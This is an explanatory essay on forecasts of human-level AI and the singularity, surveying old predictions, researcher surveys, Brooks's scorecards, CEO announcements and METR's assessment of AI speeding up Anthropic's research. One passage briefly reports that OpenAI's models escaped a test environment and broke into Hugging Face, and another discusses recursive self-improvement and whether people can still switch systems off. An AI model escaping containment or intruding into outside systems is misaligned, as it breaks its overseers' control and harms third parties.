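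All five forecasts whose dates have passed were too early, but some were more careful than others. Simon, a founder of AI who later won the Nobel prize in economics, gave machines twenty years and did not hedge. Good said only that his machine was more likely than not to be built in time, so we can't conclude much about his judgement from a single miss. Minsky, who co-founded the AI laboratory at MIT, predicted success within a generation, which the table counts as thirty years. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted him as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. He later said the magazine had misquoted him.

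In the abstract of his essay, Vinge predicted that the means to create superhuman intelligence would exist "within thirty years", a deadline that passed in 2023. He also gave fixed dates, because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years. In *Technological Singularity*, a version of the same essay, Vinge writes that he would be surprised if the event came "before 2005 or after 2030". That forecast has about four years left.

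Moravec estimated that matching the brain would take about ten trillion calculations a second, and he expected supercomputers to manage that before 2010. They reached that speed in the early 2000s, but nobody knew how to give them human-level intelligence. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, describe this kind of mistake as confusing "grind" with "insight". People are fairly good at predicting how long a large amount of known work will take but bad at predicting when someone will have a new idea, which is why mathematicians seldom say when they expect a proof of a famous conjecture. A forecast based on computing power holds only if building AI needs no new ideas, which many forecasters assumed without argument.

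Kurzweil's prediction that a machine will pass the Turing test by 2029 has the best prospects of the old forecasts. Armstrong and Sotala cite it as a prediction that can be checked without rewording. The roboticist Rodney Brooks (2026), a singularity skeptic, judges in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* that chatbots have already gone far past the old comparisons, though not consistently. Few people still care about the test, however, and Brooks notes that the press has largely stopped using it to measure progress.

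A forecast that AI will arrive by a certain year can fail only once that year has passed, so the table does not show that people always expect AI too soon. Anyone who said in 1965 that human-level AI would take until 2200 cannot yet have been proved wrong. Optimists also get more attention. Most of the computer scientists Donald Michie surveyed in the early 1970s did not expect human-level AI by 2014, and hardly anyone quotes them.

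### Is AI always twenty years away?

Armstrong and Sotala tried to look beyond the famous predictions. Researchers at the Singularity Institute, as MIRI was then called, had searched literature from 1950 onward and collected 257 predictions about AI, of which 95 gave a date for its arrival. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year for human-level AI. He took the midpoint of a range, the year to which an author gave a 50% chance, or the median answer if the source was a survey. If an author had dated only a partial AI or a superintelligence, he used that year without adjusting it. Some cases required judgement, such as whether to read "during this century" as a range or a deadline.

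The predicted dates were scattered, often fifty years apart, but many fell about twenty years after the prediction was made. Of the 62 predictions that the paper classed as expert, 21 put AI between 16 and 25 years away, as did 13 of the 33 that it classed as non-expert. Fifteen predictions had already failed, and their time spans followed much the same pattern. One explanation is that twenty years is near enough to make forecasters' work look important but far enough away that nobody will check the prediction during their careers.

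The "Maes-Garreau law", which Kevin Kelly named in 2007, is the claim that experts expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from dying. Armstrong and Sotala found that the data did not support it. They could estimate the predictor's life expectancy for 55 predictions, and only 12 of the dates fell within five years of it. This result therefore doesn't support critics who attribute belief in the singularity to a fear of death.

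The paper's most striking result, that experts and amateurs made the same predictions, came from a spreadsheet error. Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts, a project that studies forecasts about AI, noticed in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (2016) that the published data had no column for whether someone was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column that recorded how each person arrived at the prediction, where one possible entry was "expert authority". That entry covered both experts who trusted their intuition and laypeople who relied on experts. As a result, Brad Darrach, the journalist who wrote the *Life* article, counted as an expert, while the AI theorist Marcus Hutter did not. Good, Moravec, Kurzweil and Brooks each appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction.

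Armstrong then regrouped the predictions by each author's field. People working specifically on AGI placed it 10 to 25 years away in 54 per cent of their predictions, compared with 47 per cent for futurists, 27 per cent for other AI researchers and 13 per cent for everyone else. Half of the predictions in that last group placed AGI more than 75 years away. These percentages are based on very few predictions, but the groups do seem to differ. We can't infer from this which group is right. People who expect AGI soon have more reason to work on it, so their optimism may have come before their expertise.

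There are other reasons to distrust experts' dates. Psychologists have found that people become good judges when they see many similar cases and quickly learn whether they were right, but nobody can practise predicting the first human-level AI. Armstrong's companion study, *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, examined five predictions, from the Dartmouth conference of 1956 to Kurzweil's. It found that experts were generally overconfident and that explicit models did better than their judgement. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* found that old and recent predictions were spread out in much the same way, apart from the very oldest. This is weak evidence that forecasters had not been learning from events.

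### What do surveys of researchers show?

More recent surveys suggest forecasters are now learning. In four surveys, AI Impacts has asked researchers when there will be a 50 per cent chance of machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business site Portfolio, gives the dates.

| Survey taken in | 50 per cent date | Years away |
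|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 2059 | 37 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 18 |

The predicted date moved nineteen years earlier between the first survey and the last. If AI were always the same distance away, the date would have moved eight years later. Most of the change happened in the fourteen months between the second and third surveys, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the journal article on the 2023 survey, puts this shift at thirteen years, one more than the table implies.

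Forecasters with no bias should revise their dates later about as often as earlier. Three revisions in the same direction suggest that the typical researcher had been underestimating progress. The comparison is imperfect because the group surveyed also changed. According to AI Impacts, the 2022 survey drew on about 700 people from two publication venues and the 2023 survey on 2,778 people from six.

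The wording of the question affects the answers even more than the year of the survey does. When AI Impacts asked when all occupations would be fully automatable, the 50 per cent date was 2116 in the 2023 survey and 2098 in the latest one. The latest date is 56 years after the one for machines beating people at every task, although jobs consist of tasks and such machines could presumably do every job. The surveyors are not sure why the gap is so large. Because the answers depend so much on wording, they are better evidence of which way opinion is moving than of when anything will happen.

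The latest survey's sample is also a weakness. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading venues in 2023, received 2,052 replies and analysed 1,580 of them. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at such venues. The answers were more than 18 months old when the results appeared in September 2026.

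Researchers gave the date of 2042 when it was 18 years away, which is within the range that was common among the failed predictions. That is a good reason for wide error bars, but a prediction of "twenty years" repeated every year will eventually be right once, so the earlier failures don't rule out 2042.

A much smaller poll points to earlier dates. The news site Cybernews questioned 103 AI researchers online in early October 2026, and Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports the results. The poll defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it was not trained for. Of the researchers, 22 per cent said that AGI already exists, 24 per cent expected it within two years and 19 per cent within three to five years. Only 4 per cent thought it impossible. This definition is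 easier to meet than beating people at every task, which may explain part of the difference from 2042. Yet just over half of the researchers also thought that AGI would take a fundamental breakthrough, the kind of event whose timing Armstrong and Sotala consider very hard to predict.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, made an even bolder forecast in a November 2026 update titled *Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All*. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) lists the update among its references. The forecast can be checked by the end of 2027.

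### Have the sceptics done better?

Sceptics have made bad predictions too. Armstrong and Sotala quote a Boeing engineer who said, of a plane that carried ten people, that nobody would ever build a bigger one. But most sceptics avoid giving dates, so their record is hard to check.

On 1 January 2018, Brooks published dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and robotics, and human spaceflight, and he has promised to grade them every year until 2050. Most are dated "no earlier than" a given year, a few are dated "by" a given year, and others are marked "not in my lifetime", meaning not before 2050. In his January 2026 scorecard, he concludes that the predictions have held up well, although he was a little too optimistic overall. For example, he had expected that by 2025 there would be products that could converse without falling into recognisable patterns and keep track of context over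 a long time. He thinks chatbots can do the first but still lack the memory for the second.

Brooks's "no earlier than" predictions can fail only if the event comes early, and they count as correct even if it never comes. He now thinks his dates for people on Mars were wildly optimistic, yet he expects to mark them "not wrong" in 2032 and 2036. In a mid-2026 update, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, he graded seven more predictions early, which left 19 open. He counted most of the seven as correct but admitted that he had been too optimistic in expecting regular suborbital tourist flights by 2026. In two of the seven, he predicted that certain robots would not be in use before 2028. He has seen no solid demonstration of either kind, so his early grades for those two seem likely to hold.

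Some of Brooks's other grades are too generous. In 2018 he predicted that the next big thing in AI "beyond deep learning" would emerge between 2023 and 2027 from work that researchers had already published. Deep learning is the training of neural networks with many layers. Brooks marks the prediction correct because he counts large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT, as the next big thing. He admits that he had no idea what it would be and was lucky with the date. But a large language model is itself a deep neural network, as he explains elsewhere in the same scorecard. He also expected the popular press to be reporting by 2020 that the era of deep learning was over. The era wasn't over, and this is the clearest case in which he underestimated progress.

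Brooks also predicted that no major US city would have a driverless taxi service with a free choice of pick-up and drop-off points before 2032, yet Waymo, a Google company, was running driverless taxis in five major cities in 2025. He has a category called "hemming and hawing" for cases like this, in which something looks like the predicted event but falls short of what its promoters had promised. Waymo's cars still send requests for help to remote staff. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, they sent so many at unlit traffic signals that they blocked intersections while waiting for replies. Brooks therefore has a point about the technology, but passengers were travelling in taxis with no driver, and a believer in the singularity who tried to rescue a forecast this way would get little sympathy.

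Even if we mark these grades down, Brooks has done much better than the forecasters whose dates have passed. He attributes this to distinguishing between how fast research ideas appear, how fast hype grows, how fast companies deploy a technology on a large scale, and how fast the economy changes. He thinks people go wrong when they assume these all move at the same pace. Simon, for example, went straight from early research programs to predicting machines that could do all human work.

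Several of Brooks's open predictions conflict with the singularity's timetable. He does not expect any AI system before 2030 to have a continuous existence, in which each day builds on the last, even at the level of a mouse. He does not expect a robot that seems as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog before 2048, three years after the date Kurzweil predicts for the singularity.

### Has it already happened?

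In 2026 some heads of AI companies began to announce the singularity instead of predicting it. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in May that humanity was standing in its "foothills". The Week reports that Elon Musk declared its arrival in a post on X a few weeks before Sam Altman declared it too. In a podcast released on 25 July, Altman said, "We're now, like, in the singularity," according to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026), and he expected it to be hugely positive for the world.

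Altman had made a similar claim a year earlier. In his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, he wrote that "we are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started". The Indian Express reports that he also predicted AI capable of genuinely new scientific insights by 2026 and robots doing physical tasks in the real world by 2027. People can now start to check the first prediction against the manuscripts that OpenAI published on 6 October 2026 with *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, which the mathematician Klainerman (2026) cites in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*. If mathematicians find genuinely new ideas in the manuscripts, the prediction was right.

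The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied that nobody should take the announcements seriously, because none of the speakers had defined what they meant. The criticism is fair in Musk's case, because his statement cannot be tested until he says which singularity has arrived. Hassabis used his metaphor to claim only that a steep climb lies ahead, which could describe the approach to any version of the singularity. Several years of slowing progress would count against his claim, but he gave no date by which the climb must begin.

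Altman's statement is specific enough to test. Khaleej Times' *What is the AI singularity?* (2026) cautions that it does not mean OpenAI has achieved AGI or built a system that can improve itself endlessly. Klainerman also reads Altman's claim as more qualified than Vinge's. On this reading, Altman claims that AI will speed up research, including research on AI, and so bring faster progress. This version of the singularity, as accelerating change, would be false if AI capabilities began to improve more slowly or if AI turned out not to speed up research.

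With that meaning, however, Altman has no reason to say "now", because he describes the curve as having no tipping point. If being on the curve is enough, he could have made the same announcement ten years ago, when, by his account, he and his colleagues discussed the singularity over lunch without taking it very seriously.

Altman's phrase "event horizon" suggests the singularity in Vinge's sense, which requires minds greater than ours. Bostrom observed that a person falling into a black hole can cross the horizon without noticing any change. If the singularity is like that, nobody can confirm or refute Altman's claim when he makes it, but it can be tested later. If forecasts made before 2026 predict the 2030s no worse than older forecasts predicted their own futures, people crossed no horizon. Failing to predict AI would not be enough to show that they had crossed one, since people were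 already failing to predict it in 1965.

Few researchers think that superintelligence already exists. In the Cybernews poll that Playtech reported, 5.9 per cent, or about six people, said that it does.

About a quarter of the same group thought that AI able to improve itself recursively, which the intelligence-explosion sense of "singularity" requires, already exists. Bostrom sees only its "first stirrings". He compares using current AI to working with a brilliant recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job", because the systems do not keep learning as they work. Brooks's mouse prediction also depends on this ability to keep learning. Klainerman says that some experimental systems, such as the Darwin Gödel Machine, can already propose and test changes to themselves, including changes that make them better at making further changes, but argues that this alone does not demonstrate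 a self-sustaining acceleration of general intelligence. A claim that the explosion has begun would be false if the gains from each round of improvement kept shrinking.

A looser meaning, common in the press, is technological growth beyond human control. Marcus answers that people can still switch the machines off and that they fail to do so mainly out of greed. Days before Altman's podcast appeared, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This may make Marcus's reply sound complacent, but OpenAI had reduced its usual safeguards for the test, and Riemer and Peter see the episode as a gross failure of security governance rather than an emerging superintelligence. Their explanation is the simpler one. The break-in doesn't show that growth itself has escaped control, because that would require systems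 that kept advancing after people had seriously tried to stop them.

Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, dismissed talk of the singularity and of AI consciousness as speculative and "made up". This is too broad as a reply to Altman, because people can measure whether AI speeds up research. Marcus doubts that future generations will look back on any single moment as the singularity, and says that if they do, it will not be a moment in this decade. His claim is more specific than Huang's, and it is also a dated prediction, which can be checked at about the same time as Vinge's.

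## Is AI already speeding up its own development?

AI companies now use their own models to write most of their code and run some of their experiments. That alone doesn't show that AI is improving faster. A company could automate all its programming and still wait just as long for its next model if programming wasn't what slowed it down. The evidence has to show that research moves faster because AI does more of it. Until November 2026, most of the evidence came from the companies themselves, and much of it covered only how much of the work AI does.

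### What the companies counted

In June 2026 Anthropic announced that its Claude models had written more than 80 per cent of the code added in May to the shared programs its engineers work on. Tom's Hardware noted that the figures were self-reported and unaudited, and that Anthropic released them days after filing to go public.

AI's share of the code could be 80 per cent even if Anthropic produced no more code than before. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* also reports that in the second quarter of 2026, each engineer merged about eight times as many lines of code a day as in earlier years. Anthropic warned that counting lines measures quantity rather than quality, and that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

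Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimated how writing eight times as much code affects research output. He assumed that each line of code is as good and as concise as before 2025, and applied several standard economic models. All of them implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled an Anthropic researcher's effective output. He presented this as his own opinion and said that others at METR disagreed.

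A simple case shows why the models' estimates are so high. Suppose that a researcher's output is proportional to code raised to the power *s*, where *s* is the share of research that consists of coding. If *s* is one third, eight times as much code doubles the output, and if *s* is one half, it multiplies it by 2.8. Bottlenecks elsewhere in the job can raise these estimates. If research needed code and other work in fixed proportions, researchers would have no use for eight times as much code unless they were also doing eight times as much research. The weakest assumption is that each line of code is worth as much as before. If Claude's code is wordier than a person's, or if more of it goes into tools that nobody needed much, the same eightfold rise implies a much smaller increase in research output.

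Anthropic also tested its models on tasks taken from its own work. On the hardest and least clearly specified coding tasks, Claude succeeded 76 per cent of the time in May 2026, a rise of 50 percentage points in six months. In another test, each new model has to make a piece of training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 made it run about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it run about 52 times as fast in April 2026. Few parts of AI research are as easy to grade as this task, which a computer can score by timing the code.

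In September Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research Claude "leads", with people supervising. The share rose from under 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so the index is too high if they overrate Claude's role. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of the trend. It has Claude leading Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and plausibly close to fully automating it by the end of that year.

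Even if Claude did its 26 per cent of the work instantly and without supervision, however, that alone would make the whole go only 1.35 times as fast, because people would still have to do the other 74 per cent. Any larger gain has to come from Claude's help with the work that people still lead.

On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced in a post called *Research acceleration* that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern". OpenAI defines this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set the priorities. Help Net Security reported that a person still had to step in during more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. OpenAI's next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and it claims to be "making strong progress" towards it, as quoted in The Indian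 Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Such an intern might speed up research a lot or hardly at all, depending on how much of the research consists of well-defined tasks.

### Reasons for doubt before November

Companies can measure speed more directly by asking their staff how much faster they work, but people are poor judges of this. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. The sample was small, the questions were coarse, and METR's earlier research had shown that well-calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get. METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of a substantial acceleration before AI research is fully automated.

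Anthropic later reported that its Mythos model had made staff about four times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, taken literally, this means Anthropic would be just as well off if it stopped using AI entirely and its technical employees instead did four hours of work in every hour, including meetings and thinking. The author thought the literal claim was very unlikely to be true, but would have radically shortened his AI timelines if he had believed it.

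Other estimates from the first half of 2026 were lower. *My picture of the present in AI*, written before Mythos was announced, puts the speed-up in research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic at about 1.6 times, up from 1.4 at the start of the year. In a survey by METR (2026), participants thought AI had made them about three times as fast but had multiplied the value of their work by only 1.4 to 2. The two figures can differ because doing a minor task faster adds little value. When METR asked about different dates, they estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and forecast 2.5 for March 2027. METR saw tentative reasons to doubt that the gains were so large.

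These numbers don't show whether the feedback could sustain itself. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), the writer Ramez Naam estimated that the loop from better AI to faster AI research would have to be five to ten times stronger to do so. Whitfill and Cunningham's METR note on the economics of self-improvement concerns the same threshold. Yudkowsky put it at more than one further improvement for each improvement. Measured that way, Naam's estimate means that each improvement triggers between a tenth and a fifth of another. At a fifth, an initial gain of 1 leads to a total gain of 1 + 0.2 + 0.04 + ... = 1.25, and the process dies out. On this view, AI can speed up its own development every year without coming near an intelligence explosion.

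Some METR researchers had also expected full automation to take longer. In February 2026, Kwa described a simple forecasting model, also in the *Notes*, that predicted 99 per cent automation of AI research and development in about 2032.

### METR goes inside Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit funded by donations, then gained access to a company's internal data. It takes no payment from the companies it evaluates, though they give it access to their models. Its staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, and on 5 November they published their *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

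According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR investigated whether Anthropic's progress had sped up, how much of any increase was due to AI, and whether some bottleneck would soon stop it. METR's team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, interviewed about fifteen Anthropic staff. The team also saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, computing budgets, headcounts, records of spending on AI agents, and Anthropic's own studies of how fast its algorithms were improving.

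METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number so that researchers can compare models tested on different benchmarks. It found that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The company had made about as much progress in one year as in the previous two.

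According to The Indian Express, Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October, which METR knew only as Models 2, 3 and 4. METR's estimate was higher than the 1.7 times Anthropic had published with its Haiku 5.5 model because METR included newer models. Mowshowitz thinks the internal models rule out a single jump when Mythos appeared, with the same pace before and after. He observes that someone who saw only the public models could still argue for it.

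Overall, METR judged with high uncertainty that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. This range is wider than the confidence interval because it also allows for the index being a poor measure of progress.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train a model, had not caused the acceleration. Its best guess was that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration by October 2026, though it thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. If progress doubled from one unit a year to two, for example, AI would have supplied 0.8 of the extra unit, and Anthropic would have reached about 1.2 units without it.

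This attribution is much less certain than the measurement of speed. METR could use the records to rule out compute as the explanation, but nobody could rerun the year without Claude. METR reached its 80 per cent figure by weighing interviews, internal data and the lack of a better explanation, and readers can't see much of that evidence.

Staff made far bolder claims in informal Slack polls. Those who used Anthropic's best internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, double what they had claimed for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people had put little effort into their answers and because one person's gain does not speed up a whole company by the same factor.

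The polls and the index don't have to conflict, even if the staff were right. If AI made 55 per cent of the work 12 times as fast and left the rest alone, the work as a whole would go about twice as fast. Making that 55 per cent infinitely fast would make the whole only 2.2 times as fast. For the overall speed to much more than double, AI would have to take over some of the remaining work.

METR found that Anthropic's researchers mostly used Claude as an assistant, and that it could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely by itself. The researchers described "signs of life", which suggested that such contributions might come soon. So by October 2026 AI was improving AI in the broad sense of recursive self-improvement, but people were still running the process.

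### How good is the evidence?

Some of the doubts concern what the index measures. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, by the journalists Chan and Huamani, reports that the acceleration may hold only for well-specified tasks that a computer can grade, and not for messy tasks that are harder to define. METR's *Notes* describe a study from March 2026 in which AI agents wrote software fixes that passed every automatic test in a well-known benchmark, but the people who maintain the software would have rejected roughly half of them. Better scores on such a test do not necessarily make an AI researcher more useful to the same degree.

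Progress is also becoming harder to measure. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, meaning the best models already solve nearly all the tasks. Two weeks after the Anthropic assessment, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported on METR's tests of public models and concluded that the abilities relevant to AI research were also becoming harder to measure. Saturation by itself tends to hide progress, so it's unlikely to have created a false appearance of acceleration, but it makes precise figures for the latest models less reliable.

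"Twice as fast" also depends on how fast Anthropic was moving before, and METR allowed that its earlier pace may have been unusually slow. Other ways of analysing the same data gave accelerations of 1.1 to 2.9 times. When METR included models from every developer, the acceleration was only 1.4 times. METR offered two explanations for the gap between this figure and the 1.9 for Anthropic alone. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated what its models could do, in which case 1.9 is too high. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, in which case the industry-wide figure may be misleading.

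One rival explanation for faster progress is the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. In April 2026, Epoch AI, the research institute behind the index, found an acceleration in three of the four capability measures it examined and linked it to these models. But companies began releasing them in late 2024, so METR's baseline already includes most of their effect. Reasoning models could explain why the field sped up after 2024, but a second acceleration that began a year later is harder to attribute to them.

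The largest problem is that outsiders can't check the reasoning. Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't public, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions. METR submitted about a hundred pages, and Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence was open to several interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were very unsure how to put it together. Full access would not have settled the matter, but it would have let other researchers debate the evidence.

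Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, replied in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and conceded that the redactions make them harder to check. But he argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and would have shown other companies how to go faster, increasing the risks. He promised that Anthropic would, within weeks, publish its own analysis of its speed.

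Other details of the process also call for some caution. During the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and capabilities. One member of METR's team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) attributes the judgement of a doubling to most but not all of the staff who worked on the assessment.

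Brinsa also gives an example of why outside access is worth having, even on these terms. Anthropic announced in August that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version of the same document, which METR was allowed to read, gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that a factor above two seemed plausible. METR calculated that one of the leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The public wording was defensible, but it gave readers the impression of a smaller speedup.

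Whether the figure is just under or just over two matters under Anthropic's own rules. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out what the company will do as its models become more dangerous, includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, meeting the threshold requires progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, with AI as a plausible cause. Anthropic wrote in its stock market listing documents that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra concluded that it had already met it. She works at METR but had no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version.

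Her reading is natural, but the two comparisons use slightly different baselines. The policy uses the fastest rate that Anthropic had previously sustained, while METR used the rate from March 2024 to October 2025. If that period was slow, as METR thinks possible, Anthropic could have doubled that rate and still fallen short of the policy's threshold.

Even so, an outside group had looked at private data and found an acceleration that many informed people had not expected. Mowshowitz writes that METR's own team had not expected a substantial one, and that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. A careful sceptic can still argue for a speed-up of 1.3 times, which METR itself would not find surprising, but it is now much harder to argue that AI makes no difference to the speed of AI research.

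### Why a doubling is not yet a runaway

In the growth model used earlier, capability *A* grows at the proportional rate *cA*^*p*. If the index behaves like the logarithm of capability, as Elo ratings do for the odds of winning, then its slope is this growth rate, which METR found had roughly doubled. The doubling could come from a one-time increase in *c*, which would not lead to a runaway, or from growth in *A* with *p* positive, which would.

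There are two good reasons why *c* might have risen, and neither requires the next model to be better at research than this one. A company speeds up when researchers who did not use coding agents start using them all day, but it can only make that change once. It can also spend more on running its agents, which helps for as long as the budget grows.

Suppose Anthropic now makes two "old years" of progress in each calendar year, where an old year is the progress it used to make in twelve months. The table shows how long each further pair of old years would take. After each pair, the speed doubles with positive feedback, stays the same with zero feedback, and falls by a fifth with negative feedback.

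| | *p* above 0 | *p* = 0 | *p* below 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next two old years | 6 months | 12 months | 15 months |
| Two more | 3 months | 12 months | 19 months |
| Two more | 1.5 months | 12 months | 23 months |
| Total for six old years | 10.5 months | 36 months | 57 months |

In the first column, all later two-year blocks of progress at the old rate would together fit into another month and a half, so progress in the model becomes infinite after twelve months. Similar reasoning is behind Cotra's warning that, if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. METR's report has one rate for the period before October 2025 and another for the period after, which is enough to show that progress sped up. We would need at least a third rate to see whether the acceleration compounds.

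A third measurement could come fairly soon. If feedback were as strong as in the first column, Anthropic would be moving at about four times its old pace by the spring of 2027, and an assessment like METR's should be able to detect that. If the speed rose by only 10 per cent with every two old years, *p* would still be positive, but with estimates running from 1.3 to 3, it would take many measurements to distinguish such weak feedback from none.

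METR found no evidence that limits on algorithms, training compute, computing power for experiments or data would prevent further progress in the following twelve months. But it was not confident in this assessment, and its understanding of these bottlenecks had changed several times as more information came in. Partly for this reason, it saw a significant risk of even faster acceleration. However, finding no bottleneck within a year doesn't show that *p* is positive, because progress can slow down even when nothing prevents it, as in the third column of the table.

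### Can AI research grade itself?

The argument then turned to whether gains in AI research would spread to everything else. On 24 November the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who expects superintelligence by 2030, answered his critics in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026). He begins with a reader who uses AI every day at work and sees no sign of superintelligence. Patel largely agrees. He says that current systems are worse than people at almost everything, and that GPT-6 can solve famous open problems in mathematics but can't edit his videos. But he argues that a machine can easily check its own results in AI research, as it can in mathematics. He therefore expects AI to get good at that research first, and the research to then produce systems that are good at everything else.

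Cindy Wu objected on X that this skips the difficult part. Before a system can improve its score on a metric, someone has to define one that it can't game, and she thinks turning vague goals into such metrics is most of the work of building AGI. Patel replied that the field already has good metrics. A company training a language model to predict text can measure the model's errors on text it has never seen, and he regards lower error as progress itself, not just a sign of it. He also suggested measuring how quickly a system masters an unfamiliar video game, or testing whether a system that knows only what people had written by 1700 could work out general relativity.

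He adds that methods developed for one task have often turned out to work for many others. Researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, to improve machine translation, and it later proved good at generating images. They first developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple programming problems, and people now use these models in many other fields.

These examples are good evidence that better learning methods spread, but weaker evidence of how fast, because people did much of the work of collecting data and designing tests for each new field. In response, Patel cites a study he paid for that compared training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026. Better data explained more of the progress than better designs did, and the data improved mainly because researchers filtered it better and generated more of it artificially. Experts in AI can do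 both without knowing much about any other subject, so an automated AI researcher presumably could too. But the study used public collections of text for the first stage of training. Wu was also talking about the tasks and scoring rules that companies build for later training, and the study doesn't show that those are as easy to automate.

Patel expects automated research to make as much progress in one year as OpenAI made from GPT-3 to GPT-6, which took about six years. Research would have to go roughly six times as fast as its average pace over that period. METR's best estimate is that Anthropic's research is going at twice its recent pace, with AI that mostly assists. By the earlier arithmetic, a sixfold speedup would require AI to take over at least five-sixths of the work, including some of the training decisions that Anthropic's researchers still make.

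## Why do many roboticists doubt that machines are about to surpass people?

Patel expects automated AI research to produce systems that are good at everything else, but many roboticists doubt that those systems will soon be good at manual work. Robots can already run faster than any person, but they can't tie a shoelace or chop vegetables. Few of these sceptics think machines will never manage such tasks. Goldberg, for example, accepts that learning from huge amounts of data will eventually produce general-purpose robots, and disputes only how soon.

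### Moravec's paradox

Moravec observed in *Mind Children* that it was fairly easy to make computers do well on intelligence tests or at draughts, but very hard to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. *Embodied intelligence in 2026*, a guide for software engineers, describes this observation, now called Moravec's paradox. Goldberg applied it to physical work in an interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast. Robots can easily lift heavy objects that people struggle to lift, but it is very hard for them to clear up after a dinner party, which people do easily.

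The usual explanation is that evolution had millions of years to refine movement and perception, but language is recent. Skills that feel effortless to us may therefore be the most complicated ones we have. Goldberg only partly accepts this explanation and adds another, based on the number of dimensions in each problem.

An object in space has six degrees of freedom, three for its position and three for its orientation. A hand with fingers has about 20. At ICRA 2026, a large robotics conference in Vienna, Goldberg said that a humanoid robot's two hands and arms bring the total to more than 50, according to Leiphone's edited translation of his talk, *UC Berkeley Ken Goldberg 教授：具身数据规模落后十万年，你仍然相信数据万能吗？* Language, by contrast, is a one-dimensional string of words, and English speakers commonly use only about 20,000 of them.

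If each joint could take just ten positions, six joints would allow a million postures and 50 joints 10^50. A language model chooses its next word from about 20,000 options, so a set of examples can cover the possible words far better than the possible postures.

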